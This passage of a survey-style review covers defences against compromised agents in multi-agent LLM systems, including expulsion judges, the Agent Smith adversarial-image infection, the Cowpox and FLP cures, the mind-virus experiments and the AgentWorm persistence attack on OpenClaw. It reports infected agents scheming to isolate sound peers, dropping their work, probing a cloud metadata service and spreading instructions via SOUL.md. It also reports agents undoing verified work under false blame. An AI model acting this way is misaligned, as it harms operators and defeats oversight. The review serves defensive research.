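Xie and colleagues tested the two responses, Kick and Guide, only against suboptimal fixation. Kick raised accuracy by around ten percentage points in several tests of knowledge and arithmetic, but lowered it on programming tasks in all three types of group. Guide raised accuracy on programming tasks by two to four points. Xie and colleagues suggest that programming benefits from having more agents, so losing one hurts accuracy more than removing a saboteur helps it.

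### A rival team's rerun

Zhou and colleagues compared their own defence, INFA-Guard, with several others, including AgentXposed. They had an interest in INFA-Guard performing better, and their attack agents were not the saboteurs AgentXposed was designed to catch. The table gives the attack success rate after three rounds for groups of GPT-4o-mini agents in random topologies.

| Test | No defence | Guide | Kick |
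|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday knowledge (CSQA) | 59.3% | 55.3% | 49.0% |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 41.0% | 42.0% | 40.7% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 18.0% | 26.7% | 35.7% |
| Tool attacks | 67.5% | 49.0% | 50.3% |
| Memory attacks | 38.3% | 27.0% | 25.3% |

Expulsion helped against memory and tool attacks and, to a lesser extent, on CSQA. But on GSM8K it nearly doubled the attack success rate and reduced the share of problems that the majority solved from 81.7% to 65.0%.

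Zhou and colleagues do not explain the rise on GSM8K. One possible reason is that AgentXposed expelled sound agents, which would do the most damage on a test where most agents are already right. Expulsion cannot be the whole explanation, because Guide also raised the rate without expelling anyone. The questioning may have led some agents to abandon correct answers. The rise may also be partly due to chance, since the tests seem to have used only 60 problems each.

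The rise did not recur when the agents ran on Qwen3-235B. Kick left the GSM8K rate almost unchanged (10.7% compared with 11.0%), and Guide lowered it to 7.3%. But the benefit against memory attacks also disappeared, and the rate with Kick was 44.0%, the same as with no defence.

Interrogation also took a lot of computation. In Zhou and colleagues' measurements, the model running AgentXposed wrote about twice as much text as the agents it was protecting. Against a saboteur that only wastes time, the defence could easily take up more time than the attack.

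### Accused agents damage correct work

There is better evidence that an accusation can make an agent spoil good work. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents respond when somebody falsely blames them for a problem. Its benchmark, CAVE-BENCH, has 365 tasks in six domains. In some tasks the agent first completes the work itself, and in others it takes over finished work with a record of why it was done that way.

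Every run starts from work that the experimenters have verified as correct. A message or file then blames this work for a later failure, without saying what to change. The workspace contains evidence in favour of the work, but the facts needed to settle the matter are in an outside system that the agent cannot reach. The agent should therefore leave the work alone and ask for the missing evidence.

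In one task, an infrastructure leader blames a website's certificate setting for a fault. No replacement certificate exists, so deleting the setting would disable encrypted connections to the site. GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged this and deleted the setting anyway. Three other models given the same evidence kept the setting and asked the certificate provider to check.

Mao and colleagues measured the harm by replaying a fixed set of events, such as 60 attempts to connect to the website, on the final state. They tested 14 models in Claude Code, Anthropic's software for running coding agents. The table shows seven of them.

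| Model | Accepted the false accusation, at least in part | Damaged correct work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.5% | 12.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 8.7% | 19.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 17.0% | 23.4% |
| Grok 4.5 | 29.0% | 27.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.0% | 48.2% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 51.8% | 60.06% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 68.7% | 60.0% |

Some agents damaged the work without accepting blame. In 11.5% of its runs, Claude Opus 5 cited the evidence supporting the existing work and then made a harmful change. Such an agent might deny a false accusation when questioned and still undo correct work.

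When the accusation came from someone in authority, an average of 35.8% of the replayed events failed, the highest figure for any type of pressure. A judge with the power to expel agents might have a similar effect.

Mao and colleagues' results give reason to doubt two parts of AgentXposed's approach. An accused agent may confess falsely, and a suspect that the system tries to guide back to its task may start "correcting" sound work. However, their experiment did not test expelling agents or cutting off their messages, and the agents faced accusations of faulty work rather than of secretly serving an attacker.

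### When most of the expelled agents are sound

Suppose a judge that can expel agents monitors 100 of them, 5 of which are compromised. It catches 90% of compromised agents and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. On average, it expels 4.5 compromised agents and 9.5 sound ones, so about two thirds of the expulsions are mistakes.

The same judge looks much better in a test with many attackers:

| Compromised agents in 100 | Compromised agents expelled | Sound agents expelled | Sound share of those expelled |
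|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 100% |
| 5 | 4.5 | 9.5 | 68% |
| 40 | 36 | 6 | 14% |

AgentXposed's precision of about 80% was measured in small groups that each contained a saboteur, so it would probably be much lower in a large system with few attackers. *When Agents Go Rogue* (2026) tests a detector that reads the internal activations of the agents' models. It varies the share of compromised agents from 0% to 40% and measures the false positive rate, which is good practice, but most of its figures are averages over those levels, which can hide how the detector performs when attackers are rare.

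Repeated judging makes the problem worse. If the judge reassesses every agent each round and its errors are independent, it will have expelled about 39 of the 95 sound agents after five rounds. In practice, it would probably flag the same unusual but sound agents each time. It would then expel fewer sound agents, but they might be the ones with the most specialised jobs.

Expelling two uncompromised agents for each compromised one can still be worthwhile. In the example with 5 compromised agents, a single round of expulsions reduces total harm if leaving a compromised agent in place does more than 2.1 times as much harm as losing an uncompromised one. The harm is likely to exceed that threshold if the compromised agent could leak customer records, but less likely to if it only recommends clumsy code.

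Confessions have the same base-rate problem. Suppose the judge accuses all 100 agents and, generously, that every compromised agent confesses. If sound agents accept blame as often as GPT-5.6 Sol did in CAVE-BENCH, 39 of them will confess too, and a confession will be right only 11% of the time. At Claude Sonnet 5's rate, between three and four sound agents would confess, and a confession would be right about 60% of the time. These figures are only illustrations, because agents may respond differently to an accusation of sabotage. An operator needs to measure how often sound agents confess to know how reliable a confession is.

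### Letting the group vote

The agents could decide together whom to expel, but then a malicious agent would take part in the decision. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Insider Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Consensus Systems*, studied how one such insider affects a group trying to agree. Three honest GPT-4o agents, each starting at a random position on a line from 0 to 20, had ten rounds to meet at one point. A fourth agent was either neutral or an insider trying to keep the others apart.

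| Fourth agent | Runs in which the sound agents agreed | Average length of a run |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 95% | 4.3 rounds |
| Insider following written instructions | 86% | 4.6 rounds |
| Insider trained to disrupt agreement | 83% | 4.9 rounds |

The insider's own position did not count towards agreement, so it disrupted the group only by influencing the others. The trained insider caused 13 more failures in 500 runs than the one given written instructions, a difference that could be due to chance. Sun and colleagues call their results preliminary, and meeting on a line is much simpler than deciding whether an agent is malicious.

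The study shows that an insider can block or delay agreement, but not that it can steer a group to a decision of its choice. Xie and colleagues provide some evidence of steering, since their saboteurs led groups to inferior answers. But delay may be enough for an agent facing expulsion, because it can keep sending messages while the others argue.

A deadline would limit the delay. For example, if the agents have not agreed after two rounds, the system could hold the suspect's messages by default. But an insider could then silence an uninfected agent by accusing it and stalling the vote. Once infected agents are in the majority, they can outvote the rest. In the *Mind Viruses* experiments, infected agents did try to isolate uninfected ones.

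### Evidence rules, outside judges and reversible quarantine

One way to reduce wrongful expulsions is to require evidence that someone can check. Mao and colleagues tested a rule of this kind on GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3, requiring the agent to present new, independently checkable evidence from the workspace before undoing verified work. The rule cut the share of runs with damage from 41.9% to 13.2%. The share fell to 11.9% with a software gate that also blocked irreversible actions until the agent cited such evidence or a user confirmed the actions a second time. It was 10.8% with a third version, which activated the gate only when the recent transcript showed signs of a false confession or of ignored evidence.

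All the accusations in CAVE-BENCH were false, so an agent that rejected every accusation would have got a perfect score. The results therefore do not show how often these rules would stop an agent from fixing a real fault.

A rule of evidence for expulsion could require something like a record of a forbidden tool call, and treat a confession or a low honesty rating only as a reason to look further. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues suggest borrowing credit assignment from research on groups of learning agents. Credit assignment estimates how much an agent contributed to a result by comparing what happened with a baseline. For instance, an investigator might rerun a failed job without the suspect's messages. If it still fails, the cause may be a faulty tool or bad data that all the agents shared, and expelling the suspect would not help. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues warn that investigators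 who overlook such causes may blame benign agents.

Evidence rules will miss some saboteurs, because an agent that checks everything twice to delay a job leaves much the same record as one that is just careful.

A judge outside the group is harder to influence than members who have been talking to the suspect for several rounds, but it still has to work out whether the suspect is lying. At the UK AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026, *Did you lie?*) tested lie detectors on 13 models they had trained to hide a behaviour. One group of models, for example, deliberately did worse on mathematics questions in English. The models wrote about the hidden behaviour in their private reasoning but denied it when asked directly, so a denial is weak evidence of innocence.

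Three of the detectors used the models' internal activations or the probabilities of their answers. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, was between 0.50 and 0.65, where guessing would score 0.50. A language model that read the private reasoning scored 0.82, partly because Cooney and colleagues had selected models whose reasoning revealed what they were hiding. A judge that was right about 82% of compromised agents and 82% of sound ones would expel 4.1 compromised agents and 17.1 sound ones from the group of 100.

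Since judges of this quality will make many mistakes, the penalty should be easy to undo. For example, the system could hold a suspect's messages and suspend its permissions, but keep its memory and unfinished work while a second judge reviews the case. If that judge has the same error rates as the one in the first example and its errors are independent, an average of 4.05 compromised agents and 0.95 sound ones will remain in quarantine. The other 8.55 sound agents can return to work, but so can an average of 0.45 compromised agents. Another 0.5 will never have been quarantined because the first judge missed them.

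The improvement depends heavily on the judges being independent. Two judges that run the same model and read the same transcript will often make the same mistakes, so the second should use a different kind of evidence, such as tool logs, or be a person. The group also has to work without the suspected agents during the review. For programming tasks, where AgentXposed's expulsions lowered accuracy, the review would have to be quick or the system would need an uncompromised agent to fill in.

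## Spreading a cure instead of isolating: Agent Smith and Cowpox

Expelling a suspect agent or holding its messages deprives the group of that agent's work, even if the suspicion is wrong. Another approach leaves every agent connected and spreads a cure through the same channels as the infection. Researchers have tried this on agents that exchange images, in response to a 2024 attack called Agent Smith.

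### One altered image in many albums

Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Smith*, simulated groups of agents that chat about pictures. Most of the agents ran LLaVA-1.5, a small model from 2023 that takes both text and images as input. Each agent had an invented character, a record of its last three exchanges and an album of ten images. In every round, the simulation paired the agents at random, with one questioner and one answerer in each pair. A conversation had four steps:

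1. The questioner writes a short plan describing the picture it wants to discuss.
2. A retrieval program picks the image in the questioner's album that best matches the plan.
3. The questioner writes a question about the image and sends both to the answerer.
4. The answerer replies and adds the image to its own album. If the album is full, its oldest image drops out.

The attacker puts a slightly altered image in one agent's album. The alteration makes the retrieval program choose this image almost regardless of the plan, and both agents in the conversation then tend to write a harmful sentence that the attacker has picked. The answerer also keeps the image, so it can infect another agent the next time it is a questioner.

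Unlike Lee and Tiwari's attack text, the altered image doesn't need instructions telling each agent to copy it, because the agents already share images routinely.

In groups of 256 agents, between 88% and 94% had written the harmful sentence by round 16, depending on the version of the attack and how varied the conversations were. By round 24, more than 99% had. If the attack didn't spread between agents, an attacker who compromised one agent per round would reach only 32 agents, an eighth of the group, in 32 rounds.

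The attack required detailed knowledge of the agents' model and retrieval program. It also worked on a mixed group in which half the agents ran a different model, but Gu and colleagues had prepared the image using both models. When they altered the image too slightly, it often kept spreading but no longer made agents produce the harmful sentence. A monitor that reads only the agents' messages would therefore miss agents that carry the infection without showing it.

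*MIP against Agent* (2025) extends the idea to more practical agents that operate a computer from screenshots. It uses altered images to attack them and describes how a compromised agent could post such an image on social media for other agents to pick up.

### When the infection dies out

Gu and colleagues describe the spread with one equation, in which c is the share of agents that have the altered image in their albums:

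dc/dt = βc(1 − c)/2 − γc

The infection rate β is the chance that a questioner with the image infects an answerer without it. The recovery rate γ is the chance that an infected agent loses the image in a given round, for instance because it drops out of a full album.

The first term gives the new infections and the second gives the recoveries. In a random pair, the questioner has the image with probability c and the answerer lacks it with probability 1 − c, so the pair produces a new infection with probability βc(1 − c). The first term is halved because there are half as many pairs as agents.

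Early in an outbreak, 1 − c is close to one, so the equation becomes roughly dc/dt = (β/2 − γ)c, and the infection grows if β is greater than 2γ. If β is 2γ or less, meaning the reproduction number β/(2γ) is one or less, the infection dies out. This holds even for a large outbreak, because a higher c leaves fewer agents to infect.

For example, suppose 100 of 1,000 agents are infected and β is 0.8. The next round brings 1,000 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.9 / 2 = 36 new infections. What happens next depends on the recovery rate:

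- If γ is 0.1, 10 agents recover and the number infected rises to 126. It keeps rising until new infections equal recoveries, at a share of 1 − 2γ/β, or 75% of the agents.
- If γ is 0.5, 50 agents recover and the number infected falls to 86. It keeps falling towards zero.

Thresholds of this kind predate language models. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites Kephart and White's epidemic model of computer viruses, in which infection persists only above a threshold set by the contact and cure rates.

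According to the equation, a defender can limit the spread by lowering β or raising γ. Smaller albums raise γ because images drop out sooner. In one test, the share of agents misbehaving at once reached 90% in round 18 with albums of ten images and in round 23 with albums of two. The smaller albums slowed the attack but did not bring it below the threshold.

### Why a larger population gives little extra time

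With a β of 0.8 and a γ of 0.1, the number of infected agents grows by about 30% per round at first. At that rate, it takes about nine rounds to grow tenfold, whether from 10 agents to 100 or from 100,000 to a million. The time to saturation therefore grows with the logarithm of the population, so a population a thousand times larger takes only about 26 more rounds to saturate.

Gu and colleagues calculate that, with perfect transmission and no recovery, infecting a billion agents would take only about 14 rounds longer than infecting a million. Their equation treats time as continuous, which slightly exaggerates the speed of the spread. If agents instead interact in separate rounds, the number of infected agents can grow by at most 50% per round, and the difference is about 17 rounds.

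The largest simulation in Agent Smith had about a million agents, and the attack reached nearly all of them before round 32. The paper's introduction says this run started from one infected agent, but to save computation, the experimenters put the image in 1,024 albums at the start. Starting from a single album would probably have taken another 14 to 17 rounds, so the conclusion about speed still holds.

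The same logarithm appears in *Peer to Peer Networks for Defense Against Internet Worms*, which models worms that scan the Internet for vulnerable machines. It also models a defence in which machines pass software patches to one another, so the patches spread much as the worm does.

### A cure that travels by the same route

In *Cowpox*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to Agent Smith. They named their defence after the mild disease that gave people immunity to smallpox. It is designed for large systems in which the defender controls only a few agents, perhaps because the others run on strangers' phones.

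Agents that carry the defence chat like any others, but a model checks their answers for harmful content. If an answer looks harmful, the agent replaces the image that led to it with a cure, a harmless image altered to rank slightly above the infected one in retrieval. The defender can make the cure from a clean image or by altering the infected image further until it no longer produces the harmful sentence.

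In one example, an agent called Mary receives the infected image in round 3 and starts passing it on in round 4. In round 25, another agent sends her the cure. The infected image is still in her album, but the retrieval program now ranks the cure higher, so in round 26 she passes on the cure instead. The cure also protects uninfected agents while it stays in their albums.

Wu and colleagues tested Cowpox on groups of 128 LLaVA-1.5 agents, with four agents in each group (about 3%) running the defence. The table shows the range of results across four versions of the attack.

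| | No defence | Cure made from infected image | Cure made from clean image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest share infected at once | 99–100% | 55–76% | 55–78% |
| Share infected in round 50 | 94–99% | 2–3% | 0–3% |
| Share infected at least once by round 32 | 94–100% | 84–91% | 84–92% |

Cowpox nearly ended the outbreak, but most agents had already misbehaved at least once. Some of the published figures also contain errors. In one undefended test, 61% of agents were reported as infected in round 16, but only 44% were reported as having been infected at any point up to then. The overall pattern is clear enough, but small differences between the columns mean little.

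The cure also restored most of the information in the infected images. Wu and colleagues found that agents' answers about cures made from infected images closely matched their answers about the original pictures, scoring 0.82 to 0.87 on BLEU, a measure of shared wording that runs from 0 to 1. Answers about the infected images scored 0.01 or less.

### How many agents need the defence

The cure copies itself once it exists, so a few defended agents can be enough to end an outbreak. With more defended agents, the cure starts sooner. Increasing their number to 16 out of 128 lowered the peak share of infected agents to about 40%.

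A rough calculation shows why four defended agents act so late. Suppose the number of infected agents grows by half each round. A defended agent can receive the infected image only when it is an answerer, which happens in half the rounds. On average, the four will have received the image once between them by the time about a sixth of all agents are infected, however large the system is. The cure then starts from one agent, when about 21 agents are infected in a group of 128, or 85 in a group of 512. This fits Wu and colleagues' finding that the outbreak peaked later and at a higher level when they enlarged the group to 512 and kept four defended agents.

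The detector does not have to be very accurate. A missed image matters less than it would in a quarantine, because the defended agents will probably receive it again. With a single check, the detector was right in 84.7% of cases, with 2.8% false positives and 12.5% misses. These figures add up to 100%, so the errors seem to be shares of all the cases tested, which would make the false positive rate among harmless answers higher than 2.8%.

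False positives have a different effect here than under isolation, because each one could release an image designed to spread. At a rate of 2.8%, four defended agents would raise three or four false alarms over 64 rounds with no attack under way. Wu and colleagues found that Cowpox had almost no effect on the quality of agents' answers in an uninfected system, so these images may do little harm.

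### What the proof covers

Wu and colleagues prove that the cure overcomes the infection if the probability that it converts an infected agent (ε) is higher than the probability that the infection converts a cured one (η).

Suppose 200 of 1,000 agents are infected, 100 have the cure and 700 have neither. A questioner with either image passes it to an agent with neither 80% of the time. The cure also converts infected agents 80% of the time (ε), but the infection converts cured agents only 30% of the time (η). Random pairing gives these results for one round:

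| Questioner | Answerer | Expected pairs | Agents converted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infected | Neither | 70 | 56 become infected |
| Cured | Neither | 35 | 28 become cured |
| Cured | Infected | 10 | 8 become cured |
| Infected | Cured | 10 | 3 become infected |

After the round, 251 agents are infected and 133 have the cure. The infection is still growing because many agents still have neither image. But whenever infected and cured agents meet, the cure gains more than it loses, so it eventually takes over the whole group. The proof guarantees this final result but gives no upper limit on how many agents become infected first.

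It also assumes that the population is very large and mixes at random, and that agents never lose the cure. But an agent with a limited album becomes vulnerable again when the cure drops out of it.

A second claim is that a cure exists for every infected image. An infected image has to rank high in retrieval and also produce harm, while a cure only has to rank high, so it should be easier to make. This is a reasonable argument about difficulty, but it does not show that the defender will find the cure quickly or that the attacker cannot respond to it.

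Wu and colleagues tested an attacker who obtained the cure in round 65, raised its ranking further and made it harmful again. The new image started a second outbreak, but its peak was much lower than the first, so the cure gave some protection against the next version of the attack.

### What a contagious cure costs in variety

In *Cowpox*, Wu and colleagues acknowledge that defended agents tend to send only one or two cures, which can make conversations monotonous. Ma, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads*, make this their main objection. They argue that a contagious cure makes agents alike and suppresses the infection without truly restoring the agents.

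The first part of the objection follows from the proof that the cure wins. Once it has, every agent has the cure, and the retrieval program ranks it above the agent's own pictures. Ma and colleagues measure the loss of variety with entropy, which is high when agents retrieve many different images and zero when they all retrieve the same one.

They reran Cowpox on 128 agents, starting with four infected agents instead of one. The table shows the range across eight versions of the attack. The second row measures how much the conversations in a round differ in meaning, averaged over several rounds.

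| | No attack | Attack, no defence | Attack, Cowpox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of retrieved images, up to round 64 | 100% | 27–29% | 41–60% |
| Spread of meaning in conversations | 0.51 | 0.21–0.27 | 0.47–0.58 |

The cure clearly reduced the variety of images the agents discussed, though less than the attack did. Their text stayed about as varied as in an uninfected group, so the claim that Cowpox makes their answers alike is only partly right. However, their conversations drifted away from the usual subjects.

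The second part of the objection, that the agents do not truly recover, depends on how their memory works. The infected image can remain in the album after the cure arrives, as it did in Mary's case. But the album discards its oldest images first, so an infected image that arrived before the cure will also leave before it, unless the agent receives another copy of the infected image. In an agent with permanent memory, an infected item could stay indefinitely and become active again if the cure lost its high ranking.

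### Checking an agent by simulating its conversations

Ma and colleagues propose Foresight-Guided Local Purification (FLP), which deletes infected images instead of outranking them. Every agent checks itself by simulating conversations before it talks to others.

The agent takes on several invented personas with different names and personalities, and pairs them up. Each pair goes through the usual steps of planning, retrieving an image, asking and answering. Different personas should normally retrieve different images and talk about different things. If the album contains an infected image, the retrieval program will keep retrieving it and the conversations will become similar.

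FLP therefore measures the variety of both the retrieved images and the text. With four pairs, for example, the image entropy is 1.39 if all the images differ, 0.56 if three are identical, and zero if all four are identical. FLP flags the agent only if both measures fall below thresholds set using uninfected groups.

To restore a flagged agent, FLP first compares its simulated conversations with those from the previous round to estimate when it became infected. A sudden change in meaning suggests a new infection, so FLP deletes the latest image and the latest chat record. Otherwise, the infected image is probably older, and FLP searches for it by splitting the album in half, testing each half with more simulated conversations, and splitting any half that seems infected again. When a suspicious group has three images or fewer, FLP deletes the whole group. In an album of ten, removing one infected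 image this way would also delete one or two clean ones.

Ma and colleagues report that when agents were defended by FLP, no more than 5.47% of them (seven of 128) were ever infected. In most tests none were, because the agents removed the infected images before the first real conversation. When Cowpox was the defence, 94.5% of agents in one of the tests were infected at some point, and up to 40.6% were infected at the same time.

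This comparison is weak evidence of which method is better where both are possible, because FLP runs on every agent and Cowpox ran on only a few. Cowpox is for operators who cannot use FLP because they do not control every agent.

In separate detection tests, FLP caught 88% to 100% of infected agents and wrongly flagged about 6% to 7% of uninfected ones. Ma and colleagues say that 70% of the agents in these tests were infected, but the precision and accuracy they report fit a share of 30%. In an uninfected group of 128, FLP would wrongly flag about eight agents in each round. Each would lose at most a few images, a much smaller penalty than expulsion.

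In a test on 1,000 agents, the repair removed 97.7% of infected images and kept 80.6% of clean ones. FLP kept the variety of retrieved images at 100% in the tests on LLaVA-1.5, but on another model, InternVL2-8B, it had fallen to 54% by round 64, still above Cowpox's 18%.

Simulating with four personas took twice as long as with one, and eight took four times as long. With only two, FLP caught just 7.5% of infected agents, probably because two personas make only one pair, which leaves nothing to compare it with. Ma and colleagues suggest running the checks while agents are idle, but an infected image could then spread between checks.

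They argue that FLP would be hard to evade because an attacker would have to vary the infected agents' behaviour while keeping it reliably harmful. They don't report testing an attack designed to do this. An image that the retrieval program selects only occasionally might pass the check and still spread slowly.

### Cure or quarantine?

A contagious cure, like content filtering against Code Red, needs only one successful detection. It also keeps healthy agents in contact and can reach agents that the defender does not control.

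However, the cure starts after the infection and spreads at a similar speed. In the Cowpox tests, most agents had misbehaved before the group recovered. Quarantine is the better choice if a single harmful act, such as leaking customer records, could do permanent damage and the infected agents can be quarantined quickly enough. Vaccines that operators place in agents' memory before an attack would avoid the cure's delay.

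The agents also have to trust whoever makes the cure. A cure and an infected image look much the same to an ordinary agent, since both arrive from another agent and rank unusually high in retrieval. An attacker who took over a defended agent could send out harmful images as cures. A digital signature could show where an image came from, but checking it would require new software on every agent, which Cowpox is meant to avoid.

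Agents also receive the cure without asking for it. *Ethics in rotten apples* (2023) models a similar case in conventional security, in which a benign "white worm" enters vulnerable devices and forces them to install updates. The forced update closes the security hole, whereas the Cowpox cure leaves it open and relies on it to spread. The cure may also displace images that an agent needs for its work, and the agent's owner may not know why they are missing.

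Cowpox may be difficult to adapt to agents that exchange text. It works because the retrieval program selects one image at a time, so a higher-ranking image replaces the infected one. The agents in Lee and Tiwari's towns retrieved three memories at a time. A cure placed in their memory might appear alongside the attack text instead of replacing it, and the model could follow either.

Defenders could combine a cure with quarantine, but cutting off an infected agent completely would also stop the cure from reaching it. G-Safeguard's quarantine would work better with a cure because it blocks only a suspect agent's outgoing messages. The suspect could then receive the cure without infecting other agents.

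## Instructions that survive a reset: the mind virus experiments

In the Agent Smith simulations, newer images eventually pushed an infected image out of an agent's album. Agents that keep files have no such limit, and a harmful instruction in a file can outlast the conversation that delivered it. In August 2026, Papadopoulos and colleagues, from the Anthropic Fellows Program, the Swiss university EPFL and the AI company Anthropic, published experiments on such infections, which they call mind viruses. A mind virus is an idea or goal that leads an agent to pass it on after adopting it.

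The experiments bear on what should happen during a quarantine, although they did not include one. After cutting an agent off, an operator might simply end its conversation and start a new one, but in these experiments that did not remove the instructions.

### Six agents on one project

In one setting, six coding agents worked on a shared software project for 30 turns each. They took jobs from a common list, edited the same files, ran commands and messaged each other. Each kept its own memory file. One was an attack agent that had instructions to spread an ideology and could only send messages.

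Two of the ideologies, concern for whales and concern for the welfare of AI systems, were mostly harmless. The third called for one country to dominate the world, and the fourth called for AI systems to dominate humans. To find instructions that spread well, Papadopoulos and colleagues had a language model rewrite candidate instructions over several generations, keeping the versions that worked best.

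At the end of each run, the experimenters told the agents that a wipe was coming and gave them one more turn to save what was important to them. Another language model then scored each memory file from 0 to 3. An agent counted as infected only if its file scored 3, meaning the file clearly advocated the ideology.

The harmless ideologies spread on nearly every model tested. The AI-dominance ideology spread among agents running Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 or Qwen 3.5 32B, but not among those running GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Haiku 4.5. This comparison somewhat favours the resistant models, because the experimenters had refined the harmful instructions on Gemini 3 Flash after failing to make them spread on Haiku.

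The topology made a large difference to how far infections spread. In fully connected groups, the attack agent could message all five others. In another layout, it could message only one agent, which could then message the remaining four. Only a few infections got past this connecting agent.

That is encouraging for isolation, but the experimenters had refined the instructions only in fully connected groups, where the attack agent could do much of the persuading itself. An attacker who knew about the connecting agent could refine the instructions to get past it.

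Attackers may not need an infection to spread in a group like this, because all six agents share one machine and compromising any one of them gives access to it. Papadopoulos and colleagues expect spreading to matter more inside companies, where an agent with valuable permissions may be several steps away from any agent that outsiders can reach.

### Infected agents that wanted to isolate sound ones

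In runs with harmful ideologies, some infected agents tried to use quarantine against the uninfected ones. They labelled these agents hostile and discussed converting them or cutting them off. In one message, an infected agent called another agent a "Hostile Artifact" and proposed locking down the shared code against it. In another, an infected agent treated a peer's silence as a refusal to comply and proposed isolating that agent and ignoring or overwriting anything it sent except an acknowledgement. The sender also described the network as "83% pure", which would mean that five of the six agents were infected.

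Papadopoulos and colleagues describe such scheming as "pretty common" in their runs on Gemini 3 Flash. The attack agent started some of it, but it also arose between agents that were initially uncompromised, so removing the attack agent would not necessarily have ended it.

The mind virus experiments measured how often agents schemed against others, not how often they succeeded in isolating one. One agent's final memory file listed two other agents' memories as purged, but this claim is weak evidence that anything happened to them.

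In the AI-dominance runs, some agents also stopped their assigned work, added the ideology to a file that runs whenever a command line opens, and wrote programs to copy it into other files. In one of 20 runs, an agent used a network command to probe the internal information service of the cloud provider hosting the experiment. None of this caused real harm. With one case in 20 runs, the true rate could be as high as about 25%, so the experiment cannot show that such escalation is rare.

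These agents had no official power to quarantine each other, and they should not be given access to the controls for cutting agents off. An operator who receives a demand to remove one agent should also examine the agents making the demand.

### Why wiping a conversation does not clean an agent

The coding experiment measured what agents saved before a wipe. Another setting, the virus chain, tested what they did afterwards. It is a simplified model of a large network in which agents meet briefly.

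Each agent in the chain has its own sandbox, a closed environment with files and a command line. It works in sessions, and the experimenters erase its conversation after each one. It starts with a memory file and a file called SOUL.md, which holds its character and goals. The software inserts SOUL.md into the agent's system prompt at the start of each session. The experimenters copied this arrangement from OpenClaw and used OpenClaw's standard SOUL.md by default.

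Agents can edit both files. If one agent persuades another to copy harmful instructions into SOUL.md, erasing the conversation leaves the instructions in place. They return in the system prompt at the next session, and the agent may have no record that they came from another agent.

To start a chain, the experimenters put harmful instructions in one agent's SOUL.md and connected that agent to an uninfected one, with ten turns each. They repeated this session several times, wiped the conversations, and connected the newly infected agents to new targets. Each step from one set of agents to the next is called a hop.

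Besides ideologies, they tested instructions to carry out four actions:

- creating a text file that advertises a cryptocurrency;
- changing the version-control program Git so that it silently marks files;
- deleting files from a user's home directory;
- running an installation script from an unknown source.

All four spread on Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. After a small drop at the second hop, the infection rate stayed roughly constant. The table shows how much the results depended on where an infected agent had stored the instructions.

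| Where the instructions were | Share of attempts to spread | Next agent infected | Sender failed to pass them on | Recipient did not take them up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOUL.md, loaded into the system prompt | 88% | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Other files | 12% | 17% | 68% | 14% |

The difference comes mainly from the sender. Agents usually acted on instructions in their system prompt but often overlooked or dismissed those that were only in another file. When a sender did pass the instructions on, the success rates were closer, at about 71% and 55%.

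According to Papadopoulos and colleagues, an infection tends to grow when each infected agent has more than 1/p contacts, where p is the probability that a contact infects the other agent. For instructions in SOUL.md, the rate of 0.55 gives a threshold of 1.8, so two contacts are enough to sustain the spread. For instructions in other files, the rate of 0.17 gives a threshold of 5.9, so it takes six.

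Only contacts with uninfected agents count, and they add up until somebody removes the instructions, even if conversations are erased every night.

The rule also shows what a partial reset might achieve. Suppose an infected agent has the instructions in both SOUL.md and other files, and meets ten uninfected agents before a full clean, giving it a reproduction number of about 5.5. If the operator restores only SOUL.md and the instructions in the other files keep spreading at the measured 17%, the number falls to 1.7 and the outbreak continues. With five contacts, it would fall from 2.75 to 0.85, and the partial reset would be enough to end the outbreak.

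This calculation applies to the four actions. Papadopoulos and colleagues say the AI-welfare ideology could spread just as well through ordinary files, so restoring SOUL.md would do less to stop it.

The chain also made infection easy because most agents started with no work to do, were already connected to a stranger, and could change their own system prompts. In a real network, p could be much lower and the number of contacts needed could be higher.

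### A worm that runs when the agent restarts

*AgentWorm* reports the same weakness in unmodified copies of OpenClaw, where a file called AGENTS.md holds the agent's operating rules. The worm gets an agent to add harmful instructions to this file. In 90 trials, the researchers restarted each infected agent five times, and the instructions were still there in all 90. Restarting triggered the worm's commands again 78% to 90% of the time on average, depending on how the worm had arrived.

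The 63% average success rate mentioned earlier comes from 2,250 trials on five models. A trial counted as a success only if the agent saved the instructions, carried out the harmful command after a restart and then passed the instructions on. An agent can pass the instructions on without carrying out the harmful command, which makes it a carrier with no visible symptoms.

Blocking shell commands stopped every harmful command, so the official success rate fell to zero. But agents still saved the instructions in 75% of trials and passed them on in 70%, compared with 79% and 76% without the block. OpenClaw lets agents write files through a separate tool that the block does not cover. A quarantine that removed only an agent's access to the command line would leave it able to spread the instructions.

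OpenClaw also has an optional sandbox that discards file changes at the end of a session. With the sandbox on, no infection survived a restart and none spread. This protection does not depend on the agent recognising the attack, but an agent in such a sandbox would also lose any useful changes it had made to its own rules.

Few operators seem to use this sandbox. The researchers found 82 readable OpenClaw configuration files on the code-hosting site GitHub, 14 of them from active deployments, and none had it turned on. More careful operators may not publish their configuration files, so the true share of operators using the sandbox could be higher.

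### What a reset has to remove or check

Together, the two studies suggest that a reset should cover at least the following:

- **Files loaded into the system prompt.** The operator should restore SOUL.md, AGENTS.md and similar files from copies that the agent could not have edited.
- **Memory and all other files.** Some infected agents invented new files for the instructions, so checking only the standard ones is not enough.
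- **Startup files and altered programs.** The coding agents added text to a command-line startup file, and one of the chain's four actions changed how Git works.
- **Scheduled jobs.** *Security Attack and Defense Strategies for Autonomous Agent Frameworks* (2026) describes how OpenClaw can run an agent at regular intervals and keep parts of its state between interactions. A job left on the schedule could start the attack again.
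- **Skills and outside addresses.** AgentWorm could arrive in a skill, which is an add-on package for OpenClaw, or from a web page. One version also fetched new commands from the attacker's website, so the operator has to remove the package and block the address.
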